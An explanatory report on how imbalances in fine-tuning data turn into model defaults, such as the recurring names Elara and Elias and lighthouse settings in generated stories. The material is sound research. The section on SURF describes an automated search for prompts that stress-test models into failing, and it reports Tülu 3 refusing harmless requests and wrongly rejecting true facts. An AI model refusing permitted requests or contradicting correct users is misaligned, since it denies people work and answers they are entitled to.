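# How Skewed Token Frequencies in Fine-Tuning Data Produce Persistent Model Defaults

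## How a frequency in the data becomes a default answer

A default is an output that a model gives far more often than its alternatives when the prompt leaves the choice open. If a prompt asks only for a short story, thousands of responses would be acceptable, but models tend to repeat the same few choices, such as a heroine called Elara or a lighthouse keeper. Other defaults include recurring phrases and stock self-descriptions. Many defaults are rare in human writing, so the ordinary text that makes up most of the training data does not obviously explain them. The smaller datasets that developers use late in training are a more likely source, because a few dozen examples there can make up a noticeable share of all the stories in the set.

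A skewed token frequency in the fine-tuning data can produce a stronger or weaker default, depending on how training sets the model's probabilities and how the software samples words from them.

### Tokens and training stages

A model reads and predicts text in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the usual vocabulary at roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand tokens. Common words are mostly single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. *Nichelle and Nancy* (2023) counted how often 608 first names appear in Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and found that most single-token names were more frequent on average than multi-token names.

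At each position in a text the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token) = e^(score of that token) / sum of e^(score) over the whole vocabulary

The scores depend on all the preceding text. Aboulalaâ points out that contexts with similar continuations lie close together in the model's internal representation, so a pattern from one prompt carries over to prompts that were not in the training data. When asked for a story about a beekeeper, the model can therefore draw on every story in the training set, including those about other subjects.

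Developers set these probabilities in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of general text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data anyone can inspect. They were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, then trained on 100 billion tokens of more selective material on code, mathematics and general knowledge. A model at this point does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a large pretrained model from Meta, completing an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then goes straight into scraps of web text about governors, executive orders and the calendar.

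Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches such a model to answer prompts by training it on example answers. It uses the same loss as pretraining, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum because, as Lambert explains, the model is meant to learn responses and doesn't need to predict users' queries. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that the SFT dataset for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 contains 2,152,112 examples. Another language model often writes the answers. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 to generate answers to many of the prompts. Such text is called synthetic data, and whatever the generating model overuses becomes frequent in the dataset, with nothing to distinguish it from any other frequent text.

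Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer labeled "better". A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. The preference data for the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 contains 259,922 such pairs. The labels don't have to come from people. For the reasoning version, the team took the better answer from a large model and the worse one from a much smaller model of the same family.

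In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates several answers to a prompt, a checking program or another model scores them, and the answers that score above the group's average become more likely. In Olmo 3, a mathematics answer scores 1 if it matches the reference and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, a second language model assigns a score between 0 and 1. The RL set for the instruction-following version has 171,950 prompts.

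Fine-tuning datasets are small compared with pretraining data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all of Olmo 3's post-training data at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used to pretrain the smaller model of the family.

The stages also treat frequencies differently. Pretraining and SFT push the model towards the specific text in the data, token by token. Preference training, as Lambert describes it, compares whole responses and indicates only that one is better than another. RL also scores the finished answer, so a score of 0.8 for a story doesn't specify how often the model should use its heroine's name.

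### What cross-entropy rewards

The loss in pretraining and SFT is cross-entropy:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of log P(actual token | preceding text)

The sum runs over the N tokens that count towards training. If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the sum (with natural logarithms). At 1% it adds 4.6, and at zero the loss is infinite.

A loss like this does not favour a model that concentrates its probability on the most likely token, as an invented dataset can illustrate. The dataset has 1,000 training stories, all written in response to requests that leave the heroine's name open. She is called Elara in 60 of them, and the other 940 are split evenly among 94 other names, with 10 stories each. For simplicity, every name is a single token, and the context before the name is equivalent in every story.

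Call the model's probability for Elara q. Each of the 60 Elara stories pushes her score up by an amount proportional to 1 − q, because that is how far the prediction fell short. Each of the other 940 pushes it down by an amount proportional to q. The pushes cancel when

60 × (1 − q) = 940 × q, which gives q = 60/1,000 = 0.06.

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so a perfect fit gives Elara 6% of the time and each other name 1% of the time. The average loss on the name is then 4.50. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 95 names would have a loss of 4.55, and one that gave Elara 28% of the time would have a loss of 4.65. A model that always gave Elara would have an infinite loss, because it would assign zero probability to the names in the other 940 stories.

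The training loss penalizes departures from the data's frequencies only weakly. A model that gives the name Elara a probability of 12%, double its frequency in the data, has a loss of 4.52, less than half a percent above the minimum. If training stops early or uses few examples, an error of that size could remain without anyone noticing it in the loss curve.

The result holds beyond the toy case. Aboulalaâ shows that minimising cross-entropy is the same as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the data to the model, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero only when they are identical. He also shows that this divergence splits into one term for each context, with frequent contexts counting for more. The model therefore fits separate proportions for each kind of preceding text, so the frequency that matters is how often a token follows that kind of text.

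### Which frequency a fitted model should reproduce

Suppose that the 1,000 stories belong to a fine-tuning set of 100,000 examples, and that the other 99,000 are code, mathematics and factual questions in which Elara never appears. She appears in 60 examples, which is 0.06% of the whole dataset but 6% of the examples that answer a request for a story. A model that fits the data well should also include her in 6% of the stories it writes, because a story request matches the context in which that proportion held. Measuring her actual share of the model's stories requires running the model many times.

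The data rate is how often an item occurs in the training data, and the output rate is how often it occurs in what the model writes. The amplification factor is the output rate divided by the data rate. Suppose 6% of the heroines in the training stories are named Elara, and the model gives 6% of its own heroines that name. The factor is 1 when the data rate is measured over the stories. Measured over the whole dataset, the data rate drops to 0.06% and the factor rises to 100, even though the model uses the name exactly as often as the stories do.

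The measured gap between a model's training data and its output can depend on which training examples are counted. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the share of women in pictures of 62 occupations made by the image generator Stable Diffusion with their share in its training images. Women made up 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but only 10% of the generated engineers. However, captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected, and the test prompts never mentioned it. Among training images with engineer captions that had no gender word, the share of women was also 10%.

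The apparent amplification averaged 12.57 percentage points across all the occupations when the comparison used every caption that named the occupation. It fell to 8.66 points when the researchers removed the gendered captions, and to 4.35 when they also limited the comparison to the captions closest in wording to the prompts. Hardly any amplification remained when they prompted the generator with the training captions.

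*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) divides a feature's frequency in a text model's output by its frequency in a general corpus. Across 13 models, "delve into" appeared on average at 3,660% of the corpus rate, or about 37 times as often. The prompts covered assorted topics but mostly called for formal explanation, while the corpus contains every sort of document. Where a developer had not published its training data, Mahapatra used an open collection called The Pile as a substitute. He says explicitly that models may have learned the right proportions for each context and that the prompts simply select a narrow, formal slice of the data, which he calls context shift. He also describes a self-reinforcing effect, in which one heading or bullet point makes the next more likely. A ratio against the whole corpus does not show how much of the 37-fold difference comes from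 either cause, so it is weak evidence that training exaggerated anything.

Matching prompts to training examples still takes judgement. Someone studying the name Elara has to decide whether the comparison group is all stories, all fantasy stories or only stories written in response to one-line requests, and the name's share may differ in each.

### Temperature and repetition

A trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then has to pick one. The simplest method is to draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ argues that this method is accurate because a continuation that is right in 45% of similar contexts should appear 45% of the time, and always choosing it would over-represent it.

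Most software adjusts the probabilities before sampling a token, mainly through a setting called temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned distribution unchanged, as *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) notes. Higher temperatures flatten the distribution, and lower ones concentrate it on the tokens that were already most likely.

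In the invented dataset, Elara is 6 times as likely as each of the 94 alternatives. Sampling at temperature T changes that ratio to 6^(1/T), while the alternatives remain equally likely.

- At T = 0.7, the ratio is 6^1.43 = 12.9, and Elara's share is 12.9 / (12.9 + 94) = 12%.
- At T = 0.5, the ratio is 6^2 = 36, and her share is 36 / (36 + 94) = 28%.
- As T approaches 0, the ratio grows without limit and her share goes to 100%.

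The last case is greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most likely token. If the most common name appears in only 6% of the training stories, the model gives that name every time, even though its learned probability is still exactly 6%.

Top-p sampling, another common adjustment, has a milder effect here. It keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9, and discards the rest. In the example it keeps Elara and 84 of the other names and discards ten, which raises Elara's share only to 0.06 / 0.90 = 6.7%.

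The calculation is more complicated for real names because a name can span several tokens, and temperature acts on each token in turn. If a tokenizer split Elara, Elena and Eleanor into pieces that all began with "El", the three names would pool their probability at the first step and gain from a low temperature together. The direction of the effect is still the same. At a temperature of 0.7, which Mahapatra's study used, some amplification should appear even if the model fits its data perfectly.

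The output rate follows one chosen item. To measure repetition in general, without deciding beforehand what to look for, researchers use the collision probability: the chance that two independent answers to one prompt are the same. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, two draws both land on the first with probability p₁², both on the second with probability p₂², and the collision probability is the sum of these squares. For the perfectly fitted model it is

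0.06² + 94 × 0.01² = 0.0036 + 0.0094 = 0.013.

Two stories in a row give their heroines the same name about once in 77 tries. The heroine is called Elara in 6% of the stories, but that name accounts for 28% of the matches, because the chance that both stories use a name is the square of its frequency, which gives common names extra weight.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) start from the collision probability, the chance that two answers are the same. They interpret its inverse as an effective number of choices, the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability. They then divide the model's collision probability by that of the population the model is meant to represent. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, in which the model's answers repeat more often than the population's, and a ratio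 of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices. For long texts, which almost never match exactly, they use a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of exact matches.

| How the software picks the name | Elara's output rate | Amplification factor | Collision probability | Effective number of names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 6% | 1 | 0.013 | 77 |
| Temperature 0.7 | 12% | 2.0 | 0.023 | 44 |
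| Temperature 0.5 | 28% | 4.6 | 0.082 | 12 |
| Greedy decoding | 100% | 16.7 | 1 | 1 |

Every row describes the same trained model. The default can also change while the collision probability stays the same, as it would if Elara's 6% were swapped with another name's 1%.

### Three explanations

Temperature can only enlarge a lead the model has already learned, and there are three competing accounts of where that lead comes from. The simplest is copying, in which the model reproduces an imbalance in the fine-tuning data. If 6% of the training stories name a character Elara, the model learns to use the name in 6% of its own. The second is exaggeration. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) argues that training on a small dataset overfits the dominant patterns and neglects the rare ones, which would raise Elara's learned probability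 above 6%. The third is selection, in which preference or reward training makes the answers that judges favour more likely, perhaps because those answers sound typical. A name could then become a default whatever its share of the example stories.

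## Stock names and settings in generated fiction, traced to their training data

Fiction is convenient for comparing these three accounts because anyone can count how often a name or setting appears in a model's stories and, if the developer has published its training data, in that data too.

### Early tests of recurring names

Users noticed the repetition before researchers measured it. 404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* credits the software engineer Daniel May with finding that people only began searching Google for the name Elias Thorne in late 2025. When May asked several chatbots for a story, their stories often began with lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

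The strength of a default depends heavily on the request. In *AI Names*, Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of several roles. The software developer was named Marcus Chen all 100 times. For "the protagonist", the most frequent answer was Mara Chen, given 11 times. Two protagonist names drawn at random from the 100 matched only 3% of the time, as they would if there were about 34 equally likely names. Even so, 40 of the protagonists had the first name Elena.

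Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, asked 20 models for short biographies of invented experts. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the name Aris Thorne 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 used Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers, while Sonnet 4.6, released less than a year later, used that name in 6%. These percentages are rough because each model received only 30 prompts, but they were sampled at a temperature of 1, so the peaks come from the models rather than the sampling software. The paper also reports an informal search by Laforge, who found "Dr. Thorne" 204 times in 26 book descriptions in public science-fiction datasets. This makes it plausible that the surname was copied from training data, but it doesn't explain why Gemini uses "Aris".

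An informal test from September 2024 suggests that the peaks appear in the later stages of training, though a single prompt can't settle much. *Exploring Name Diversity in Modern LLMs* used a fantasy opening that broke off just before a character's name, and recorded the probability of each possible continuation. One fine-tuned model from the Qwen2.5 family put nearly a third of its probability on a name starting with K. Most pretrained-only models gave their top choice 4% at most. The exception was the pretrained version of Qwen2.5, at 28%, and the author concluded that it was not a true pretrained-only model.

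### Twenty thousand stories from four models

Sil Hamilton and David Mimno of Cornell University published a much larger test in May 2026. They gave each of five bare requests, including "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", to each of four models 1,000 times. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3. They produced 20,000 stories totaling about 12.8 million words, according to *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026).

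To avoid deciding beforehand what to look for, Hamilton and Mimno had a language model read each story and list its characters' first names, its settings and its occupations, copying every word exactly as it stood in the text. They then measured how many stories the most frequent words in each category covered, and cut each list at the points where the coverage curve changed direction. Eleven core words came before the first cut:

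- three names: Elias, Mara and Elara
- seven occupations: keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian and conductor
- one setting: lighthouse.

Another 50 words, including Marcus, village and attic, came before the second.

At least one of the 11 core words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" was in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1%, Elias in 26.5%, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. The method partly explains the 88.3% figure, because any collection of stories has some 11 words that cover an unusually large share of it. But it is odd for half of all stories to mention a lighthouse, even without comparing them to another collection.

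Press coverage made the pattern look even narrower. Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named 'Elias Thorne'?* reported that "Elias the lighthouse keeper" showed up in two-thirds of the stories. In fact, 66.6% of the stories contain at least one of the words "Elias", "lighthouse" and "keeper", and Elias appears in barely a quarter.

The four models also differ in which words they repeat. The table gives occurrences per million words of generated text.

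| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 7B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2,483 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 5,318 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 1,249 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 3,073 |

All four models use the lighthouse setting, but each name appears mostly in one model's stories: Elias in Gemini's, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Claude rarely uses any of the three names. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that all current models probably learned from the same preference data. That could explain the shared lighthouse, but not by itself why the names differ. Of the four models, only Olmo has open training data, so the suggestion remains a guess for the others.

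### Where the words occur in the training data

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the same 11 words in 2,700 contemporary English novels, in amateur fiction and in the data used to train Olmo. The words were uncommon in both the novels and the pretraining text. The amateur fiction came from WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post ideas for others to turn into stories. Of its 272,600 stories, 235 mention a lighthouse, 50 mention an Elias and 3 mention an Elara.

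A language model judged whether each passage in the post-training data was fiction, which yielded 78,958 stories. Only 3,053 of these, or 3.9%, contain any of the 11 words, according to the paper's text, though its counts by stage add up to 3,010. The share was 3.0% in the supervised fine-tuning data, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. Many of the stories without these words involve copyrighted characters or adult content.

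Some of the lighthouse stories trace back to WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and ChatGPT. For supervised fine-tuning of the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from DeepSeek R1. If a character in one of those answers is named Elias, the name came from R1 unless the user supplied it. The better answers in the preference data came from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B.

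The rise from 3.0% to 10.9% is suggestive, but the three percentages do not measure the same kind of influence. Olmo learns to reproduce the stories themselves only in supervised fine-tuning. Preference training does little to make lighthouses more likely if they are equally common in the better and worse answers, and the 8.0% figure doesn't separate the two. In reinforcement learning, stories already in the dataset can serve only as part of a prompt or as a reference for the judge.

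### Amplification, word by word

In the pooled output of all four models, the amplification factor relative to Olmo's post-training stories is about 11 for Elara, 46 for Elias, 240 for Mara and 300 for "lighthouse". Copying the training stories would produce almost the reverse order. Elara is the most common of the four words in those stories but the least common in the output.

The pooled figures, however, compare the output of four models with the training data of one. Mara's factor of 240 comes almost entirely from GPT-5.4-Mini, whose training data nobody outside OpenAI can inspect. The comparison looks different with Olmo's output alone:

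| Word | Training stories, per million words | Factor, four models pooled | Olmo's output, per million words | Factor, Olmo alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | about 110 | 11 | 6,626 | about 58 |
| Elias | about 54 | 46 | 893 | about 17 |
| Mara | about 22 | 240 | 85 | about 4 |
| lighthouse | about 10 | 300 | 1,959 | about 190 |

The three names now rank in the same order by frequency in the training stories and in Olmo's output, so part of the apparent mismatch came from pooling. "Lighthouse" still doesn't match, since it is the rarest of the four words in the training stories but the second most common in Olmo's stories.

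The gaps between the names are also wider in Olmo's output than in the training stories. Elara is about twice as frequent as Elias in the training stories and over seven times as frequent in the output. Elias is 2.4 times as frequent as Mara in the data and 10.5 times as frequent in the output. A low sampling temperature widens such gaps, but it would have to be around 0.37 to widen them this much. Ettinger and colleagues evaluated the model at 0.6, which would increase the ratio of Elara to Elias from 2.1 to about 3.4.

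Three names are a small sample. The rates per million words also count every mention of a name, so a heroine, who may be named dozens of times in one story, raises the rate more than a minor character named once. If Elara is usually a heroine in Olmo's stories but a minor character in the training stories, the factor for her name overstates how much more often Olmo names a character Elara.

### Whether frequency can still explain the default

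Hamilton and Mimno argue that the lighthouse stories are too rare in the training data for frequency to explain the default, and that a small dataset combined with a powerful training method can have a disproportionate effect. But the 3.9% is a share of all post-training stories, including those that answer requests for a particular cartoon character or an erotic scene. As in the invented dataset, the relevant rate is the share among stories that answer matching prompts, which here are open requests like "tell me a story". Hamilton and Mimno did not measure that rate.

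Their totals can be used to work out what copying would require. The core words appear in 88.3% of the generated stories. For them to appear in the same share of the collection's answers to open requests, there could be no more than about 3,460 such answers, or 4.4% of the stories, even if all 3,053 stories with a core word answered open requests. That is possible, since people who ask a chatbot for fiction often have something specific in mind. But the limit is generous, because "mayor" and "baker" turn up in all kinds of fiction, and "mayor" is the most common of the 11 words on WritingPrompts. If only a third of the 3,053 stories answered open requests, the limit would fall to about 1.5%.

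The differences in amplification between words are harder to explain by copying. If the core words appeared only in answers to open requests, the fan fiction and adult stories would dilute them all equally, and every word would have the same amplification factor, but Olmo's factors range from about 4 to about 190. Copying could produce that range only if the words were distributed very differently, with "lighthouse" concentrated in answers to open requests and "Mara" mostly in other stories.

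Exaggeration explains the pattern more easily. Names compete with other names and settings with other settings, so "lighthouse" could be the most common setting while having only a small share of the total. Training that amplified the most common choice in each category would then make both "lighthouse" and "Elara" more frequent. Selection by a judge who liked lighthouse stories could also explain the pattern. Sorting Olmo's open data by type of request would help considerably in distinguishing these explanations from copying, because it would show how common each word already was in the relevant examples.

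### The idea that training favours safe stories

Hamilton and Mimno also conjecture that training a model to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content may steer it toward harmless, familiar stories, giving a small group of lighthouse tales unusual prominence. They raise this as a question for further research, although Gizmodo treats it as the likely answer. The proposed effect resembles typicality bias, the tendency of people who rate text to prefer what sounds familiar.

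The conjecture would explain why the stories that models write on an open request are mostly not about sex or other people's characters, although much of the fiction in the post-training data is. But a bakery, a farm and a school are as harmless as a lighthouse, so avoiding unsafe material doesn't explain why lighthouses are more common. In the preference data, Olmo's developers always chose the answer from the larger of two Qwen models as the better one, whether or not it was safer. A preference for lighthouses could enter at that stage only if the larger model wrote about them more often than the smaller one, which could be checked by counting. In reinforcement learning, Qwen3 32B scored the answers to open-ended chat requests, so a tendency to score some kinds of story higher could matter there.

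Running the five requests on Olmo after each stage of training would test the idea. If half of the stories already had lighthouses after supervised fine-tuning, the later stages could not have created the default.

### Stock words in a million poems

A peak this high might mean that the model can no longer produce the alternatives, or only that it seldom does. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, looked for the alternatives by generating far more text. They combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics, had 19 models turn each combination into a request, and gave the resulting 70,680 requests to 16 models, which wrote 1,130,888 poems. Hamilton also led the story study.

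Stock words were common, and all 16 models used "light" in more than 40% of their poems. Other patterns, like those in the story names, were specific to one family of models. Google's Gemma 3 models used "plea" in 26% to 53% of their poems, while no other model used it in more than 2%. The Ministral models, from the French company Mistral, opened 16.8% of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

Yet the same poems contained many rare words and rhymes. Even the model with the fewest rhymes produced 9,817 distinct pairs of rhyming words, counting only rhymes no more than two lines apart. But the most common 1% of pairs made up between 31% and 50% of all rhymes, depending on the model, compared with 12% in a set of 1,442 published poems by human authors.

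That comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Each model wrote about 70,000 poems, and a larger collection picks up more pairs that occur only once or twice. This lengthens the list of distinct pairs, so its top 1% contains more pairs and covers more of the rhymes. Some of the variety also came from the requests. A poem about incarceration needs different words from one about the sea, whereas "tell me a story" doesn't specify a subject.

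Matthews and Hamilton call the pattern laziness because the models can produce varied poems but mostly don't. The rare options keep some probability, but the common ones have too much. The long tail rules out a complete loss of the alternatives, but it is little evidence of how distorted the proportions are. In the invented dataset of 1,000 stories, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises Elara's share from 6% to 28%, yet 70,000 generated stories would still include each of the other 94 names more than 500 times.

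Removing a default might only take a different request if the model has neglected the alternatives, but it would take further training if the model has lost them. Matthews and Hamilton recommend asking for something specific, because they found that unusual requests brought the models closer to human variety. Hatzel (2026) tested this kind of remedy on fiction in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, using 10 models and story ideas from WritingPrompts. The models' stories still resembled one another more than human stories did, and neither changing the temperature nor telling the models what to avoid made much difference.

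## The view that models reproduce the imbalances of their fine-tuning data

Copying can make an item a default if it is common in the examples that resemble the prompt, even if it is rare in the dataset as a whole, as the lighthouse words are in Olmo's training stories. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue this in detail in *Chunky Post-Training*, starting from how developers assemble post-training datasets.

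### Datasets built in blocks

A post-training dataset is a collection of smaller datasets, which the paper calls chunks. One chunk teaches the model programming, another mathematics, and another to refuse dangerous requests. Each chunk also contains patterns that nobody meant to teach, such as a formal tone in the prompts or a stock phrase at the end of the answers. The training loss counts the tokens of a stock phrase just like those of a solution, so the model learns both.

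The blocks also tend to show a behavior without showing its limits. A block of refusals contains many requests that deserve a refusal, but it may contain few harmless requests that look similar. The model therefore learns when to refuse from whatever distinguishes this block from the rest of the dataset, which may be wording or layout. On this view, the model learns its data accurately, and the mistake comes from how the blocks are combined.

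For example, when a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, whether 5+8=13, it answers that this is incorrect and that the correct answer is 5+8=13. The model can evidently produce the correct sum, but something about the question triggers the kind of answer that corrects a mistaken user.

### Searching for behavior that nobody intended

Murray and colleagues built a search program called SURF to find such cases systematically. It starts from a written description of a failure, such as contradicting a user who is right, and a long list of prompt attributes, such as being in Russian or asking about cars. A language model extracted these attributes from the prompts in the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute.

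In each round, SURF draws up to five attributes at a time and has a language model write a prompt that combines them. It typically produces 360 prompts, collects the tested model's answers, and has a judge score each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. Attributes in high-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round. A search takes up to 20 rounds, and about 15 searches run in parallel because each one tends to settle on a different kind of prompt.

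The team looked for five failures in seven models, including versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok from late 2025. Of the 75 prompts that each search ended with, 85% made Tülu 3 wrongly contradict the user and 97% made it refuse a harmless request. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 9% and 1%. These percentages measure the search's success, and ordinary users would see the failures much less often. When the researchers reworded the top 45 prompts from each search in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to each version, most kinds of failure still occurred in tens of percent of the answers.

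Haiku's answers to a simple arithmetic question depended heavily on the wording. It answered no all 20 times to "Is 2+5=7?" but never to "Isn't 2+5=7?" or "Is (2+5)=7?". Uncertainty about the sum is unlikely to explain this pattern. But Anthropic doesn't publish Haiku's training data, so outsiders can't search it for examples that might have caused the pattern.

### Tracing the habits of Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is better suited to this because the Allen Institute released all of the model's training data. The institute made Tülu 3 by post-training Meta's Llama 3.1, and its supervised fine-tuning dataset contains about 940,000 examples. A second program, TURF, traces a bad answer back to the training examples that may have caused it.

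A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the dataset and ten of every answer. TURF sorts the prompt descriptions into 25,000 groups with similar meanings. One judge then describes a bad answer without being told what is supposed to be wrong with it, and another picks out the descriptions that account for the failure. TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data and counts which groups the matching prompts belong to. If the bad answer's own prompt has an attribute from one of the most frequent groups, that attribute is the suspected trigger.

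SURF found that Tülu 3 writes unrequested code when a prompt uses elaborate language. TURF connected this to formal vocabulary, which accounted for 831 of the 1,000 matches. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses come from a single set of programming exercises. A model trained on this data therefore learns to associate the word with requests for programs.

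The count doesn't correct for how common an attribute is in the dataset as a whole, so a very common attribute can score highly without being the cause. The program will also return a candidate cause when the behavior comes from pretraining. It is therefore better for generating hypotheses than for confirming them.

The smallest block of data that Murray and colleagues traced contains only 220 prompts, or 0.023% of the dataset, which train Tülu 3 to identify the Allen Institute (Ai2) as its developer. Yet the model sometimes also attributes other companies' models to Ai2, including Anthropic's Claude. The pretraining data for Llama 3.1, Tülu 3's base model, runs to December 2023, nine months after Anthropic announced Claude, so it probably included the right answer.

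As with Elara, the relevant figure is the answer's share of matching examples, and nearly all the examples that ask who created an AI model give the answer "Ai2". If the model treats "who made you?" and "who made Claude?" as the same kind of question, copying the data would lead it to make this mistake.

However, someone who already knows the model's mistake can nearly always find a grouping of the training examples in which that mistake is the usual answer. The explanation that the model is copying its training data is testable only when researchers vary the suspected trigger or the data, or predict the model's output before looking at it.

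One of the mathematics sets in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data makes up 6.8% of that data. LaTeX, the markup used to typeset formulas, appears in 23% of its prompts but in only 0.07% of those in the other mathematics sets. Even if the other sets were together ten times as large as this one, 97% of the mathematics prompts with LaTeX would come from this set. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, appears in 65% of its answers. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it may invent the program's output when it copies these answers.

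The researchers added LaTeX to ordinary mathematics questions without changing their meaning. Tülu 3 then used SymPy 50% more often, and its accuracy fell because it invented results that were often wrong.

The other experiment reformatted 1,500 logic questions from the BIG-Bench benchmark to look like Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises, which often call for a one-word answer. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. The results for Qwen2-7B, an Alibaba model with different training data, barely changed, so it is unlikely that the new layout simply made the questions harder.

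### Changing the data and training again

The most direct evidence comes from new models that Murray and colleagues trained on altered versions of the dataset. In one set of experiments, they studied coconot, a block of about 11,000 prompts used to train Tülu 3 to question what users say. About 250 of these prompts ask about inventions that never happened, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the answers point out that he didn't. Tülu 3 also rejects real inventions. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it responds that he didn't.

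The new models trained on different numbers of false-invention questions and of correctly answered questions about real inventions. Removing false-invention questions or adding questions about real inventions made the models less likely to reject true facts. Every model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims, so the changes largely preserved the intended behavior. Removing the rest of coconot from the data also lowered the rate of wrong rejections. General training in disagreement therefore contributed to the habit, along with the 250 examples that matched the question's form.

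The other set of experiments concerned a harmless phrase, "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often puts at the end of its solutions to two-part mathematics problems. The pattern occurs in more than 100,000 training examples, and the phrase appears in the answers to 93% of the training prompts with parts labeled "1." and "2." The team trained a grid of models, varying how many of these examples kept the phrase and how many had it removed. A model whose SFT data lacked the phrase never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. The other models used it less often as the number of examples without it increased. The paper concludes that the model learns a probability of using the phrase.

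These results show that the data caused the habits, but not whether the models used the phrase as often as it appeared in the data or more often. In either case, its use would rise with its share of the data.

Tülu 3's original dataset is poorly suited to testing for exaggeration, because its habits are nearly universal in their own contexts. A phrase that already follows 93% of two-part problems can have an amplification factor of at most 1.08. For the false-invention questions the maximum is 1, since all of them have a rejection as the answer. Stock names in fiction are different, because one option is only somewhat more common than many others. A model could copy Tülu 3's near-universal habits accurately and still exaggerate a 6% share for the name Elara.

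Tülu 3's habit of sometimes answering plain questions in a literary style would make a better test. The dataset contains many plain questions answered with a short story. In one, a parent asks how to get a child interested in reading and receives a story about a boy called Alex. At a temperature of 1, Tülu 3 reproduces the literary style in about 8% of its answers to questions like these. That rate could be compared with the share of similar questions in the training data that are answered with a story.

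Copying does explain why adding text before an invention question made Tülu 3 less likely to reject a true fact. Almost any text had this effect, even examples of rejections. This fits a model that has learned what follows a short invention question with nothing before it, as in the training data, better than one that has learned a general tendency to disagree.

The experiments with altered datasets covered only SFT, whereas the full Tülu 3 also went through DPO and RL. Those stages strengthened some habits and weakened others in ways the researchers could not predict, but the habits generally survived. The model kept using SymPy even after RL on mathematics problems with checkable answers. The versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters used the same SFT data, and all picked up the habits the team measured, the smallest most consistently.

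### Predicting a habit from the data

TURF starts from a known failure, whereas Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, found the phrase "I hope it is correct" in Tülu 3's data before checking whether the model produced it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of text. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics, lists and LaTeX in the prompt tended to occur together with a feature for hope in the answer. The examples behind this correlation contained the phrase. It came from a formatting instruction given to the language model that wrote the answers, so an accident in producing synthetic data led the model trained on that data to use the phrase habitually.

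They then wrote new prompts to test what triggered the phrase. Tülu 3 used it for mathematics problems with several parts and a named character, and to some extent for programming problems with the same features. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version of the same pretrained model, never used it. The prediction was right about the phrase and roughly right about the trigger, but the habit extended beyond the kind of problem where the researchers found it.

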